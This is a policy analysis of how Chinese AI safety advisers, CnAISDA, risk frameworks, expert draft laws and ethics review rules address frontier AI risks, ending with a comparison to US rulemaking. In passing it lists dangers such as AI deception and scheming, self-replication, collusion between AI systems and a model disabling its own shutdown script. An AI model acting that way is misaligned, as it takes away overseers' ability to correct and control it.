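Xi was speaking about future technologies in general that January. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum, identifies his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi again calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, which he was still describing as something China should build fifteen months after the session with Zheng. That delay is not unusual. A 2019 study session on blockchain appeared in an MIIT policy document two years later.

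### Advisers, prestige and private reports

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has the best-known advisory role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council. ChinaTalk adds that he has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Neither source reports what he has told the State Council about AI.

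In 2021 Xue chaired an advisory committee to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI, which called for AI to always remain under human control. Nearly the same words appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and Xi used similar wording in 2026. Xue's committee may have helped establish the phrase, but it was an official body, and the idea is general enough to have come from several sources.

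Xue also led the drafting of a 2024 paper that described AI safety as a global public good. In April 2025 Xi called AI an "international public good". ChinaTalk finds it plausible that Xi's wording came from Xue's group but points out that the meaning had changed. The paper argued that reducing the dangers of AI benefits every country, whereas Xi was talking about sharing the technology itself, especially with developing countries.

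Andrew Yao, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, has unusual personal prestige. He runs an undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded some of China's leading AI start-ups, and in 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. That July Yao told the World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. Xi's letter did not endorse such warnings, but it probably makes it easier for Yao to give them in public.

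Chinese universities and think tanks also send officials unpublished internal reports. Internet companies used such reports to win the leadership's support on the e-commerce law. It is unknown whether scientists have done the same on frontier risks. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews about CnAISDA's origins but cite no such report.

Articles by government researchers give a rough idea of what one might contain. In March 2025 a think tank under the science ministry warned that people could use AI to design toxins or model how a pathogen would spread. It recommended that China draw up a list of dual-use technologies and register the institutions working on them. One author had helped draft several of China's five-year plans. Concordia AI observed at the time that Chinese regulations and standards had barely addressed this risk outside the Safety Framework. The CAC raised it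 in September 2026.

### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park that China also attended. According to Singer and colleagues, this gave some of China's leading AI thinkers the idea of setting up a Chinese counterpart. Several spoke in favour of one at a Beijing conference in June 2024, after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July the party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", which many observers took as a hint that an institute was coming.

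Several groups then competed for the role. Institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national "research network" for AI development and safety.

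The eventual solution was a network that included the main contenders, so the government did not have to choose one of them. CnAISDA made its debut at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names eight founding institutions:

| Institution | Type | Role in AI safety |
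|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Provides CnAISDA's address and many of its experts |
| Peking University | University | Academic member |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed laboratory | Evaluates models; hosted the June 2024 conference |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Evaluates frontier risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Co-hosted the Paris launch |
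| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng Yi's employer |
| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | Tests models and collects companies' safety commitments |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research body under MIIT | Coordinates industry associations |

CCID is an unusual member. It had played only a small part in international discussions of AI, and much of its work supports industry, including semiconductor and military companies. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to speak for economic development among members more concerned with safety.

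Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security studies centre at Tsinghua, is CnAISDA's most prominent advocate, though she does not appear on its website. She presented it in Paris and in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. She asked the major AI powers to leave room for cooperation on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fears that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models are easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

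### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

Fu said CnAISDA had government support but did not say which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues guessed that it might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a research centre at the NDRC, became the first official to confirm publicly that the government had backed the founders. His statement fits the guess but does not show who supervises CnAISDA, or whether anyone does.

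CnAISDA also has few resources. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that it had no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. British and American officials test companies' models for dangerous abilities, while CnAISDA leaves testing to its members, who decide what to test and publish.

The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses them. A document from the Paris launch contains a more important difference. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence, while the Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Setting a threshold requires deciding in advance how much danger is too much, whereas an official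 can promise early warning without making that decision.

CnAISDA's activities since its launch have mostly been meetings. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it organised a three-hour plenary session, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and CAICT released its revised safety commitments for companies.

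In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion on testing, standards and cooperation for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Yao described his team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of human thinking. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's AI safety is. That is also a priority of TC260's working group on AI safety, which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs. So at least some of what members discuss under CnAISDA's name overlaps with Chinese standards work, though that work could have gone ahead without the association.

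Before the 2025 conference, Singer and colleagues proposed it as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed. Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, but the published summary of his speech was much like the previous year's. The new commitments were voluntary and did not define the frontier risks they referred to.

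### Researchers who supply the evidence

Shanghai AI Laboratory does the kind of testing that CnAISDA itself does not. In July 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. The framework is a guideline for developers of general-purpose models and covers seven dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that runs without human control;
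- deception and scheming by the model;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

A developer first decides which of these dangers a model might pose. For each danger, the framework describes a "red line", an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line", an early sign that the model is approaching it. The developer then tests the model and puts it in one of three zones. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Development or use of a model in the red zone must stop.

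This is stricter than the voluntary commitments that CAICT collects, which set no conditions for stopping a release. But neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI can make a company follow the framework. When the two organizations applied it to 18 leading models in 2025, every model fell in the green or yellow zone.

The evaluations made Chinese work easier to compare with foreign work. Elmgren and colleagues report that Chinese researchers had done little research on strategic deception or the spread of dangerous weapons knowledge. The laboratory studied both and used Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

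The framework grew out of the "45-degree law" that Zhou Bowen presented in 2024. Under this law, safety should improve in proportion to capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Huo, the NDRC official, publicly praised it in July 2025 as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety, so at least one official in the planning agency knew the laboratory's work. The law is hard to apply because there are no agreed units for measuring safety or capability.

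Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeatedly tests models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a Risk Index that takes account of both its dangerous abilities and its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the platform's first results, from 2025, gives the increase over one year in the highest index that any model had reached:

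| Danger | Increase in the highest index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Chemical | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

This measure tracks the worst model so far, so it can never fall. If the previous record was 40 and a new model scores 60, the measure rises by 50% even if every other developer has made its models safer. Developers differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, while the indices for some Chinese model families rose sharply and then fell.

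The 2026 results were more worrying. In May Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so the tests may have changed and the August results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

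A regulator could use these results to decide which models to examine first. The CAC issued its own warnings about loss of control and biology four weeks after the August report. Given the timing, the agency may have read the report, but no public document connects it to the warnings.

### Influence gained abroad

International meetings have given Chinese scientists a reason to speak about severe risks and a chance to do so alongside prominent people. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, some of China's best-known AI scientists joined Western colleagues in a letter calling for coordinated action on AI safety. Singer and colleagues argue that this participation helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though a lower priority than economic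 growth.

Yao and Xue have also taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The fourth meeting, in July 2025, produced the "Shanghai Consensus". Its signatories asked developers to provide assurances of safety, governments to set red lines that others could verify were being respected, and funders to support research into systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had treated the danger as mostly a future one, but this one said that some systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

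Foreign scientists can sometimes help their Chinese colleagues gain access to leaders. Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned about AI for several years, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Yao also attended, though he could probably have reached Chen without Hinton's help. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI must remain under human control. Official accounts of the two meetings do not specify which dangers they discussed.

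Joint scientific reports work more slowly. Zeng Yi sat on the expert panel of the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, published an essay in a journal that the *People's Daily* manages. He divided AI risks in much the same way as the report and argued that existential risks belonged on China's national security agenda. He also suggested a new body to coordinate safety work, possibly modeled on the American institute.

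A report for the World Internet Conference may have reached the CAC more directly, because the conference has close ties to the agency. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. They proposed early warning across borders, joint limits on the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and emergency procedures that would let governments suspend dangerous experiments or stop the use of a model. According to AI Safety in China, the report covered frontier safety much more than the conference's earlier publications did and could influence the CAC.

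Most of the evidence for this influence comes from people close to the events. Concordia AI publishes the newsletter that describes many of these meetings, and took part in several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng and Scott Singer, the lead author of the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, as contributors. Their closeness gives these sources access that other observers lack, but they may overestimate how much such meetings matter inside the government.

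### Is it mainly for foreign audiences?

CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, said in July 2026 that it would strengthen exchanges with foreign institutes while "representing China". It did not claim any power over Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a say in international discussions. The United States made this role harder in March 2025 by putting one of the association's founders, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist.

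Sceptics doubt that academics have much influence at home either. Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that many academic debates about AI governance seemed to have little effect on policy. A year after CnAISDA's launch, China still had no equivalent of the British testers. Asia Society's analysts wrote in 2026 that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

The best argument on the other side is that Xi's call for early warning in April 2025 resembled the document CnAISDA had circulated in Paris two months before. ChinaTalk concludes from this that the concerns of Yao and Xue were reaching the top of the party, and Singer and colleagues more cautiously suggest something similar. But the resemblance is slight. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard terms in Chinese emergency management, so Xi's staff did not need CnAISDA to supply them. The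 thresholds, a more distinctive idea, did not appear in his speech.

CnAISDA's members have a stronger domestic record than the association itself. CAICT tests models and collects companies' promises, and Zhou's working group can propose national standards. But CAICT's first set of commitments predated CnAISDA by two months, and Zhou had the support of a large state-backed laboratory before he became chair. CnAISDA may have raised their standing, as Singer and colleagues expected, but nobody has identified a Chinese rule or standard that would have been different without the association.

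CnAISDA's diplomatic work could still lead to more testing in China. The World AI Conference's 2025 action plan calls for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, and CnAISDA's members discussed the same subject a year later. To make such an agreement, China would have to decide which institution's results count as its own, a decision it avoided in 2025 by creating a network.

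## Expert draft laws and what has become binding

Chinese law professors have been publishing complete drafts of a national AI law since 2023, but China has not yet passed one. If it does, anyone will be able to compare the law with the drafts, so the professors' influence should be easier to check than that of an adviser at a closed workshop. The rules that already bind developers were made in other ways, and they require much less on severe risks than the professors have proposed.

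### The scholars' drafts

A few months after ChatGPT came out, the State Council announced it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Several groups of scholars responded with their own drafts, none of which has official status.

The first expert draft law came in August 2023 from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a large state research institution. Concordia AI organised the English version, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A group centred on China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) published a second draft in 2024, with Zhang Linghan as a lead author. The opening article of that draft, translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), lists innovation and a healthy AI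 industry before national security among its aims. Scholars at Nanjing University Law School published the third, an "AI Basic Law", on 9 April 2026.

| | CASS | CUPL | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | August 2023 | 2024 | April 2026 |
| Length | About 30 pages | About 30 pages | 13 pages |
| Form | Comprehensive law | Comprehensive law | Short basic law that leaves details to later rules |
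| Strictest category | AI on a "negative list", which needs a licence | "Critical AI", which carries extra duties | Prohibited uses, followed by high-risk activities |
| Extreme risks | In the plans for version 4.0 | In a 2026 article by the group | A reference to "systemic risk" |

The CASS and CUPL drafts would treat developers of very capable models differently. The CASS draft would require a licence for anything on its negative list and only a filing for the rest, so whether a developer needed a licence would depend on what officials put on the list. The CUPL draft's "critical AI" category includes foundation models (general-purpose models that other products run on) above a certain scale, so it would cover a powerful model even if nobody had yet found a dangerous use for it.

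The Nanjing draft is deliberately short. Its lead author, Chen Kun, argued in 2025 for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. Concordia AI describes the draft as the first of the four. It sets different duties for developers, providers, deployers and users, gives rights to people affected by AI systems, and limits the state's use of AI.

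Zhejiang University released its own expert draft of an AI law, with eight chapters and 99 articles, on 24 September 2026, as Red Star News reported in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). The draft deals with questions that already reach the courts. *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (Caixin 财新网, 2026) gives three examples: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is liable for a chatbot's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can gather evidence. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

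Version 2.0 appeared on 7 November, six weeks later, and added detail on AI agents. In *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, Yang (杨, 2026) gives examples of the problems the draft addresses: whether a user has to pay if an agent orders the wrong lunch, whether telling an agent to transfer money makes it the user's legal representative, and whether a user's consent is enough to override a platform's refusal to let the agent in. These questions are urgent for companies that sell agents, but they have little to do with loss of control.

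### Extreme risks in the drafts

Both older groups took up the issue of extreme risks in spring 2026. CASS published an overview of ten changes planned for version 4.0 of its model law. AI Safety in China reports that one of them covers the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models. Developers would have to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes from a loss of control or from failures that spread between systems. Another change would extend these duties to AI agents.

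CUPL's article on ten research topics in AI law argues that as AI becomes more capable, the danger shifts from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It calls for safety standards for frontier technology, warning and emergency procedures, and accountability for extreme risks, including misuse and loss of control. State media shared the article widely.

Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS drafting group, had gone further in a late 2025 essay. He cited leading AI scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of a specific high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou listed this among the measures that should follow a comprehensive law.

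Only Zhou's proposal would let the government stop a developer in an emergency. The others would require developers to prevent a catastrophe, which most developers would say they are already trying to do. Zhou's proposal would still need a technical test to trigger the suspension.

The Nanjing draft is the weakest of the three on this subject. It bans uses of AI that harm national security or serve terrorism, which would presumably cover weapons. Its high-risk category includes AI in critical infrastructure and AI that might set off systemic risk through abilities such as automated decision-making or "social mobilization". In Concordia AI's summary, neither list mentions AI escaping human control.

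Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, scholars at Tongji University, have made a more practical proposal, a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models. It would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, and sort models by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. Liao and Zhang think open-source models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They want the centre because China has no adequate way to assess these models or track how they spread.

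AI Safety in China notes that CUPL has invited outside experts into its work, many of whom also wrote the CASS draft. According to the newsletter, this suggests that the two efforts are converging and that a national law, if one comes, is now more likely to mention extreme risks. That seems right, but agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence of broad support than it looks, since some of the same people are involved in both.

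### From an "AI law" to "healthy development"

The State Council's 2023 plan named an AI law, but later plans from the legislature were vaguer. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, China's leaders gained confidence in their own developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure while also promising to create and improve AI laws. AI Safety in China concluded in late 2025 that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not an urgent priority.

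Zhang Linghan argued in two 2025 essays, in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. According to AI Safety in China's summary, she did not regard legislative plans as rigid blueprints, and she saw the new wording as a turn towards updating the whole legal system. Legislators could, for example, deal with assisted driving by revising the Road Traffic Safety Law. As a lead author of one of the drafts, Zhang had some reason to interpret the change optimistically, but the revision of that law did reach the 2026 agenda.

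Official statements became more frequent in 2026:

| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| March | He Rong, justice minister | Research on AI legislation would speed up this year |
| 11 May | State Council | "Comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI should move faster |
| 11 May | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Responsible bodies should research and draft; deliberation would depend on circumstances |
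| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | "Basic, comprehensive" legislation would move faster, along with safety standards for AI's whole life cycle |

The two May plans are the most authoritative of these. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes both, and in it Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS explains that the legislature's plan lists AI as a preparatory item. The legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, also promised only more research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the cabinet's agenda also lists narrower subjects, including data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security. Officials can therefore claim progress on AI legislation through rules on these subjects, without producing a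 unified AI law.

Wang, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made the November statement at a press conference. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported it the next day and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. The NDRC can press for a law, but it does not set the legislature's timetable. Wang gave no date and no official draft is public, so a law is very unlikely before 2027.

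Some of Wang's wording resembles the scholars' proposals. Zhou and the CASS and CUPL groups had all asked for rules covering the full life cycle of AI, and "basic" recalls the title of the Nanjing draft. But Wang promised standards and ethical norms for the life cycle, which may be voluntary, and both phrases are common in Chinese policy writing. The resemblance therefore shows little more than that the scholars and the government use similar language.

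Local governments are legislating on AI without waiting for further national rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook (瞭望), presents this local legislation as useful experiments that prepare the way for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety.

### Is one law premature?

In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that a unified AI law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. One said the conditions were "not ripe", and the other called a systematic AI law "not advisable". That month Wang Hongyu, an official at the legislature's research office, set out what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) calls a tailored approach.

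Zhi made a fuller case for waiting in his July interview. He wants China to keep passing narrow rules for particular fields and to write a unified national law once legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules are working. Narrow rules have worked so far, he argues, and industries differ so much that a law covering all of them would end up as vague principles. In the meantime, he says, court cases and local legislation can supply examples.

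Those conditions are sensible, but nobody could tell when they had been met. AI will probably keep changing faster than legislators can study it, so by this reasoning the right time to legislate might never come.

Zhou works at the same CASS institute and reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers the existing rules fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly enforced. He rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, because its risks affect whole systems at once, and he thinks a law would give China more influence over international rules. His essay predates the April articles, so it is not a direct reply to them. He conceded that legal scholars had not agreed on the need for a comprehensive law.

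Others want a law that avoids rigidity. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, told *Legal Daily* that legislation should build a framework that names the values everyone in the industry must attend to, then settles which body decides which questions and by what procedure. Chen's basic law follows a similar idea. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an October report in the prosecutors' newspaper *Procuratorate Daily* (检察日报), found an early consensus among academics that China should neither expect one all-embracing law nor let the technology run unchecked.

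Several experts in that article raised the Collingridge dilemma, a problem from the philosophy of technology. Regulators can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. The dilemma is sharper for severe risks, because the conclusive evidence of harm could be a disaster.

The argument that laws are too rigid is also weaker there. A law that set technical requirements for chatbots might well be out of date in a year, but a power to suspend a dangerous project wouldn't be, because it does not depend on how the project works.

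A rule's legal rank also affects how courts can use it. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that courts can consult a departmental rule such as the Interim Measures when judging a company's duty of care, but cannot base a copyright infringement ruling directly on it. Even Zhi wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessments from departmental rules to a higher level of law in due course.

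### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law is the only national statute with a general article on AI. That article, Article 20, commits the state to supporting AI and managing its risks. The legislature added it through an amendment approved on 28 October 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025).

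The article places duties on the state and does not require developers to do anything, including test their models. Legal 500 values it mainly as a statutory basis for later rules. Zhi more generously describes the law's AI provisions as a solid foundation for keeping the technology trustworthy and controllable, and the two assessments may both be right.

Other parts of the reform have a more immediate effect. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes wider enforcement powers and clearer duties to report incidents that affect infrastructure in China. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network, the reporting duty could apply whatever the cause. It would not apply to a developer who found in the laboratory that a model could carry out such an attack.

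Some scholars think AI rules belong in cybersecurity law. Professor Zou Zugeng argues this in an article that the party newspaper *Guangming Daily* published and *Qiushi* reprinted. Cowhig (2026) translates the article in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*.

### Ethics review before a project starts

The AI ethics review measures that MIIT and nine other bodies issued in April 2026 come closest to a binding rule on frontier development. They took effect the day they were issued. Unlike the Interim Measures, they apply to research and development, so they can cover models the public has never used. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains a full translation.

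Universities, research institutes and companies must set up an ethics committee if their AI work might endanger such things as human dignity, public order, or life and health. The draft had asked for a committee only "where conditions permit", and the final text dropped that qualification. An organisation whose committee can't review the work adequately can pay an outside service centre to do it.

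A review goes as follows:

1. The project's leader submits a plan that covers the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. At least five committee members meet. They must include people with expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.
3. Within 30 days the committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it.
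4. If the project is on an official high-risk list, a group of outside experts then reviews the committee's opinion, also within 30 days.
5. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion.
6. The committee checks the project again at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list, and can suspend or end it.

The committee's criteria include whether users can control and intervene in the system and whether it can withstand extreme situations. A researcher worried about loss of control could use these criteria to ask useful questions.

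The second review is the stronger safeguard because the first committee belongs to the organisation that wants to do the research. State-owned companies under the central government apply to the relevant ministry for it, as do institutions directly under central bodies, while everybody else applies to the provincial authorities. The outside experts assess whether the committee's opinion was compliant and reasonable, which is a narrower task than judging the project afresh. They also see only projects of three kinds:

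- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

Suppose a private company wants to train a model that may learn to find and exploit software flaws. Its own committee has to consider the danger, but the project does not clearly fit any of the three descriptions, so the company could reasonably conclude that it needs no outside review. If it later turns the model into a public chatbot, the second description probably applies. But Article 26 lets projects already subject to filing or approval under the generative AI rules skip the expert review if the filing or approval process covers ethics. A very capable model could therefore reach the public without review by an outside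 ethics panel. The CAC would examine the chatbot, but mostly against standards that focus on what it says.

An autonomous agent for a chemical plant would be harder to exempt, since the third description fits it well. MIIT and the science ministry can also change the list whenever they see a need. Adding models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities would require an official notice but no new law, so safety researchers could get the list changed much sooner than they could influence the national AI law.

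The measures contain no penalties. Article 32 refers officials to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes, so they can punish a company that skips its ethics review only as far as those laws allow. Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines because oversight continues after approval. The comparison makes the system sound stricter than it is, since a drug company cannot approve its own drug. Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article of the measures requires this. Geopolitechs may be describing what registration officials ask for in practice.

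The effect of the measures depends largely on how the authorities carry them out. In August 2026 MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said several cities were being organised to practise ethics review, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). CAICT has said it will explore setting up a service centre. If it sets one up, CAICT could review companies' research as well as test their models and collect their safety promises. The measures bar a centre from doing both reviews of one project, a conflict-of-interest rule that officials added after the draft.

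The CASS scholars who wrote the first model law were working on a research project about AI ethics review at the time, so they may have had some influence here, though nobody has shown that they did. The more obvious source is the science ministry's general ethics rules of 2023, which already required a second expert review for high-risk work.

Before the measures came out, Zhang Linghan said that frontier regulation relied chiefly on researchers' ethics and timely reporting. The measures support researchers' ethics with a committee and a procedure, but they do less for timely reporting. A project leader who notices a new danger has to tell the committee or service centre that reviewed the project. The organisation also reports to the authorities annually, which is slow for an urgent danger such as a model that has learned to disable its own shutdown script.

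### Liability after the harm

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how courts should handle disputes over AI, including harms such as face-swapping, invented facts and accidents involving assisted driving. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained the opinion on state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Developers are liable only if they were at fault. Shen said the opinion also exempts open-source developers, who give their work away and cannot control what others do with it.

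A fault rule gives developers some reason to take precautions, because a court may ask whether they did what a careful company would have done. Voluntary standards and the Safety Framework could help judges decide what that is. The exemption weakens that incentive. The Safety Framework warns that a developer cannot recall a dangerous open model, which could be a reason to demand more care before release, but the court treated it as a reason to excuse the developer afterwards.

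Shen said the most contested question during drafting was whether the rules would hold back innovation. He answered that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity.

### The sceptics' case

Angela Zhang has argued that the Interim Measures do little to protect the public, and she thinks the government uses AI law largely to signal support for the industry. Much of what has happened since fits her view. Officials now describe the planned law as legislation for AI's "healthy development". The ethics review measures put a chapter on services and promotion before the chapter assigning duties, and the final AI companion rules added the word "promotion" to a chapter title.

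But a wish to encourage the industry does not explain everything. Regulators made ethics committees, which cost money, harder to avoid in the final text than in the draft. If the government had wanted only to signal support for the industry, it could have kept the draft's wording.

Geopolitechs raises a different objection, doubting that academic debates have much effect on policy. The record of the national law seems to support that doubt, since four drafts have been published in just over three years and none is official. But scholars have advised the government both to legislate and to wait, and the government's approach has been close to Zhi's advice to wait. The delay could therefore reflect that advice, though more likely the government had its own reasons and found academics on both sides.

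The sceptics are on firmer ground with severe risks, where the scholars' specific requests have gone unanswered:

| Proposal | Advocate | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the State Council to suspend high-risk AI | Zhou | Not in any binding rule |
| Duties on foundation model developers to prevent catastrophes | CASS group | Not in any binding rule; officials have promised life-cycle safety standards |
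| Accountability for extreme risks | CUPL group | General fault liability in court, with an exemption for open source |
| Risk assessment centre for open-source models | Liao and Zhang Taolüe | No such centre announced |

Most of these proposals are about a year old or less, and Chinese regulators have usually acted on a risk only after it appeared in a product, so the scholars' lack of success so far does not show that they cannot succeed. It does suggest that a well-publicised draft is not in itself evidence of influence. Zhang Linghan is named on a generative AI standard that companies must meet in practice, which is stronger evidence of her effect on Chinese AI rules than the full draft law she helped write.

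## Comparison with rulemaking in the United States and the European Union

An expert who comments on a CAC draft gets no reply, and outsiders never see the comments. An American agency that issues an ordinary regulation must publicly answer significant comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if it doesn't. But the US government has made very little of its frontier AI policy that way, relying mainly on executive orders and promises from companies, neither of which requires officials to consult the public. The European Union passed a law on AI in 2024, then recruited outside experts to write a detailed code for developers of general-purpose models.

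### How notice-and-comment works

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency normally makes a regulation in four steps:

1. It publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority.
2. It accepts written comments from anyone and usually posts them in a public online file called a docket.
3. It revises the proposal and publishes the final rule with an explanation, including answers to the significant comments.
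4. People or companies that the rule harms can ask a federal court to review it.

A comment is significant if it makes a point that, if true, would require the agency to change the rule or reconsider its reasoning, regardless of how many people make it. For example, one engineer who shows that a required test cannot work has a better claim to an answer than 10,000 people who sign the same letter.

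The courts enforce this duty. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars, because regulators had not explained why they didn't simply require airbags. In 2024 it blocked a federal air pollution plan while a lawsuit continued, finding that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer a concern raised in the comments.

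American courts also expect a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that people have a fair chance to comment on what the agency adopts. An agency that added new articles on chips and public training data, as the CAC did to its generative AI rule in 2023, might have had to ask for comments again. This requirement also gives agencies a reason to settle as much as possible before they publish a proposal.

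US federal rulemaking is slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average.

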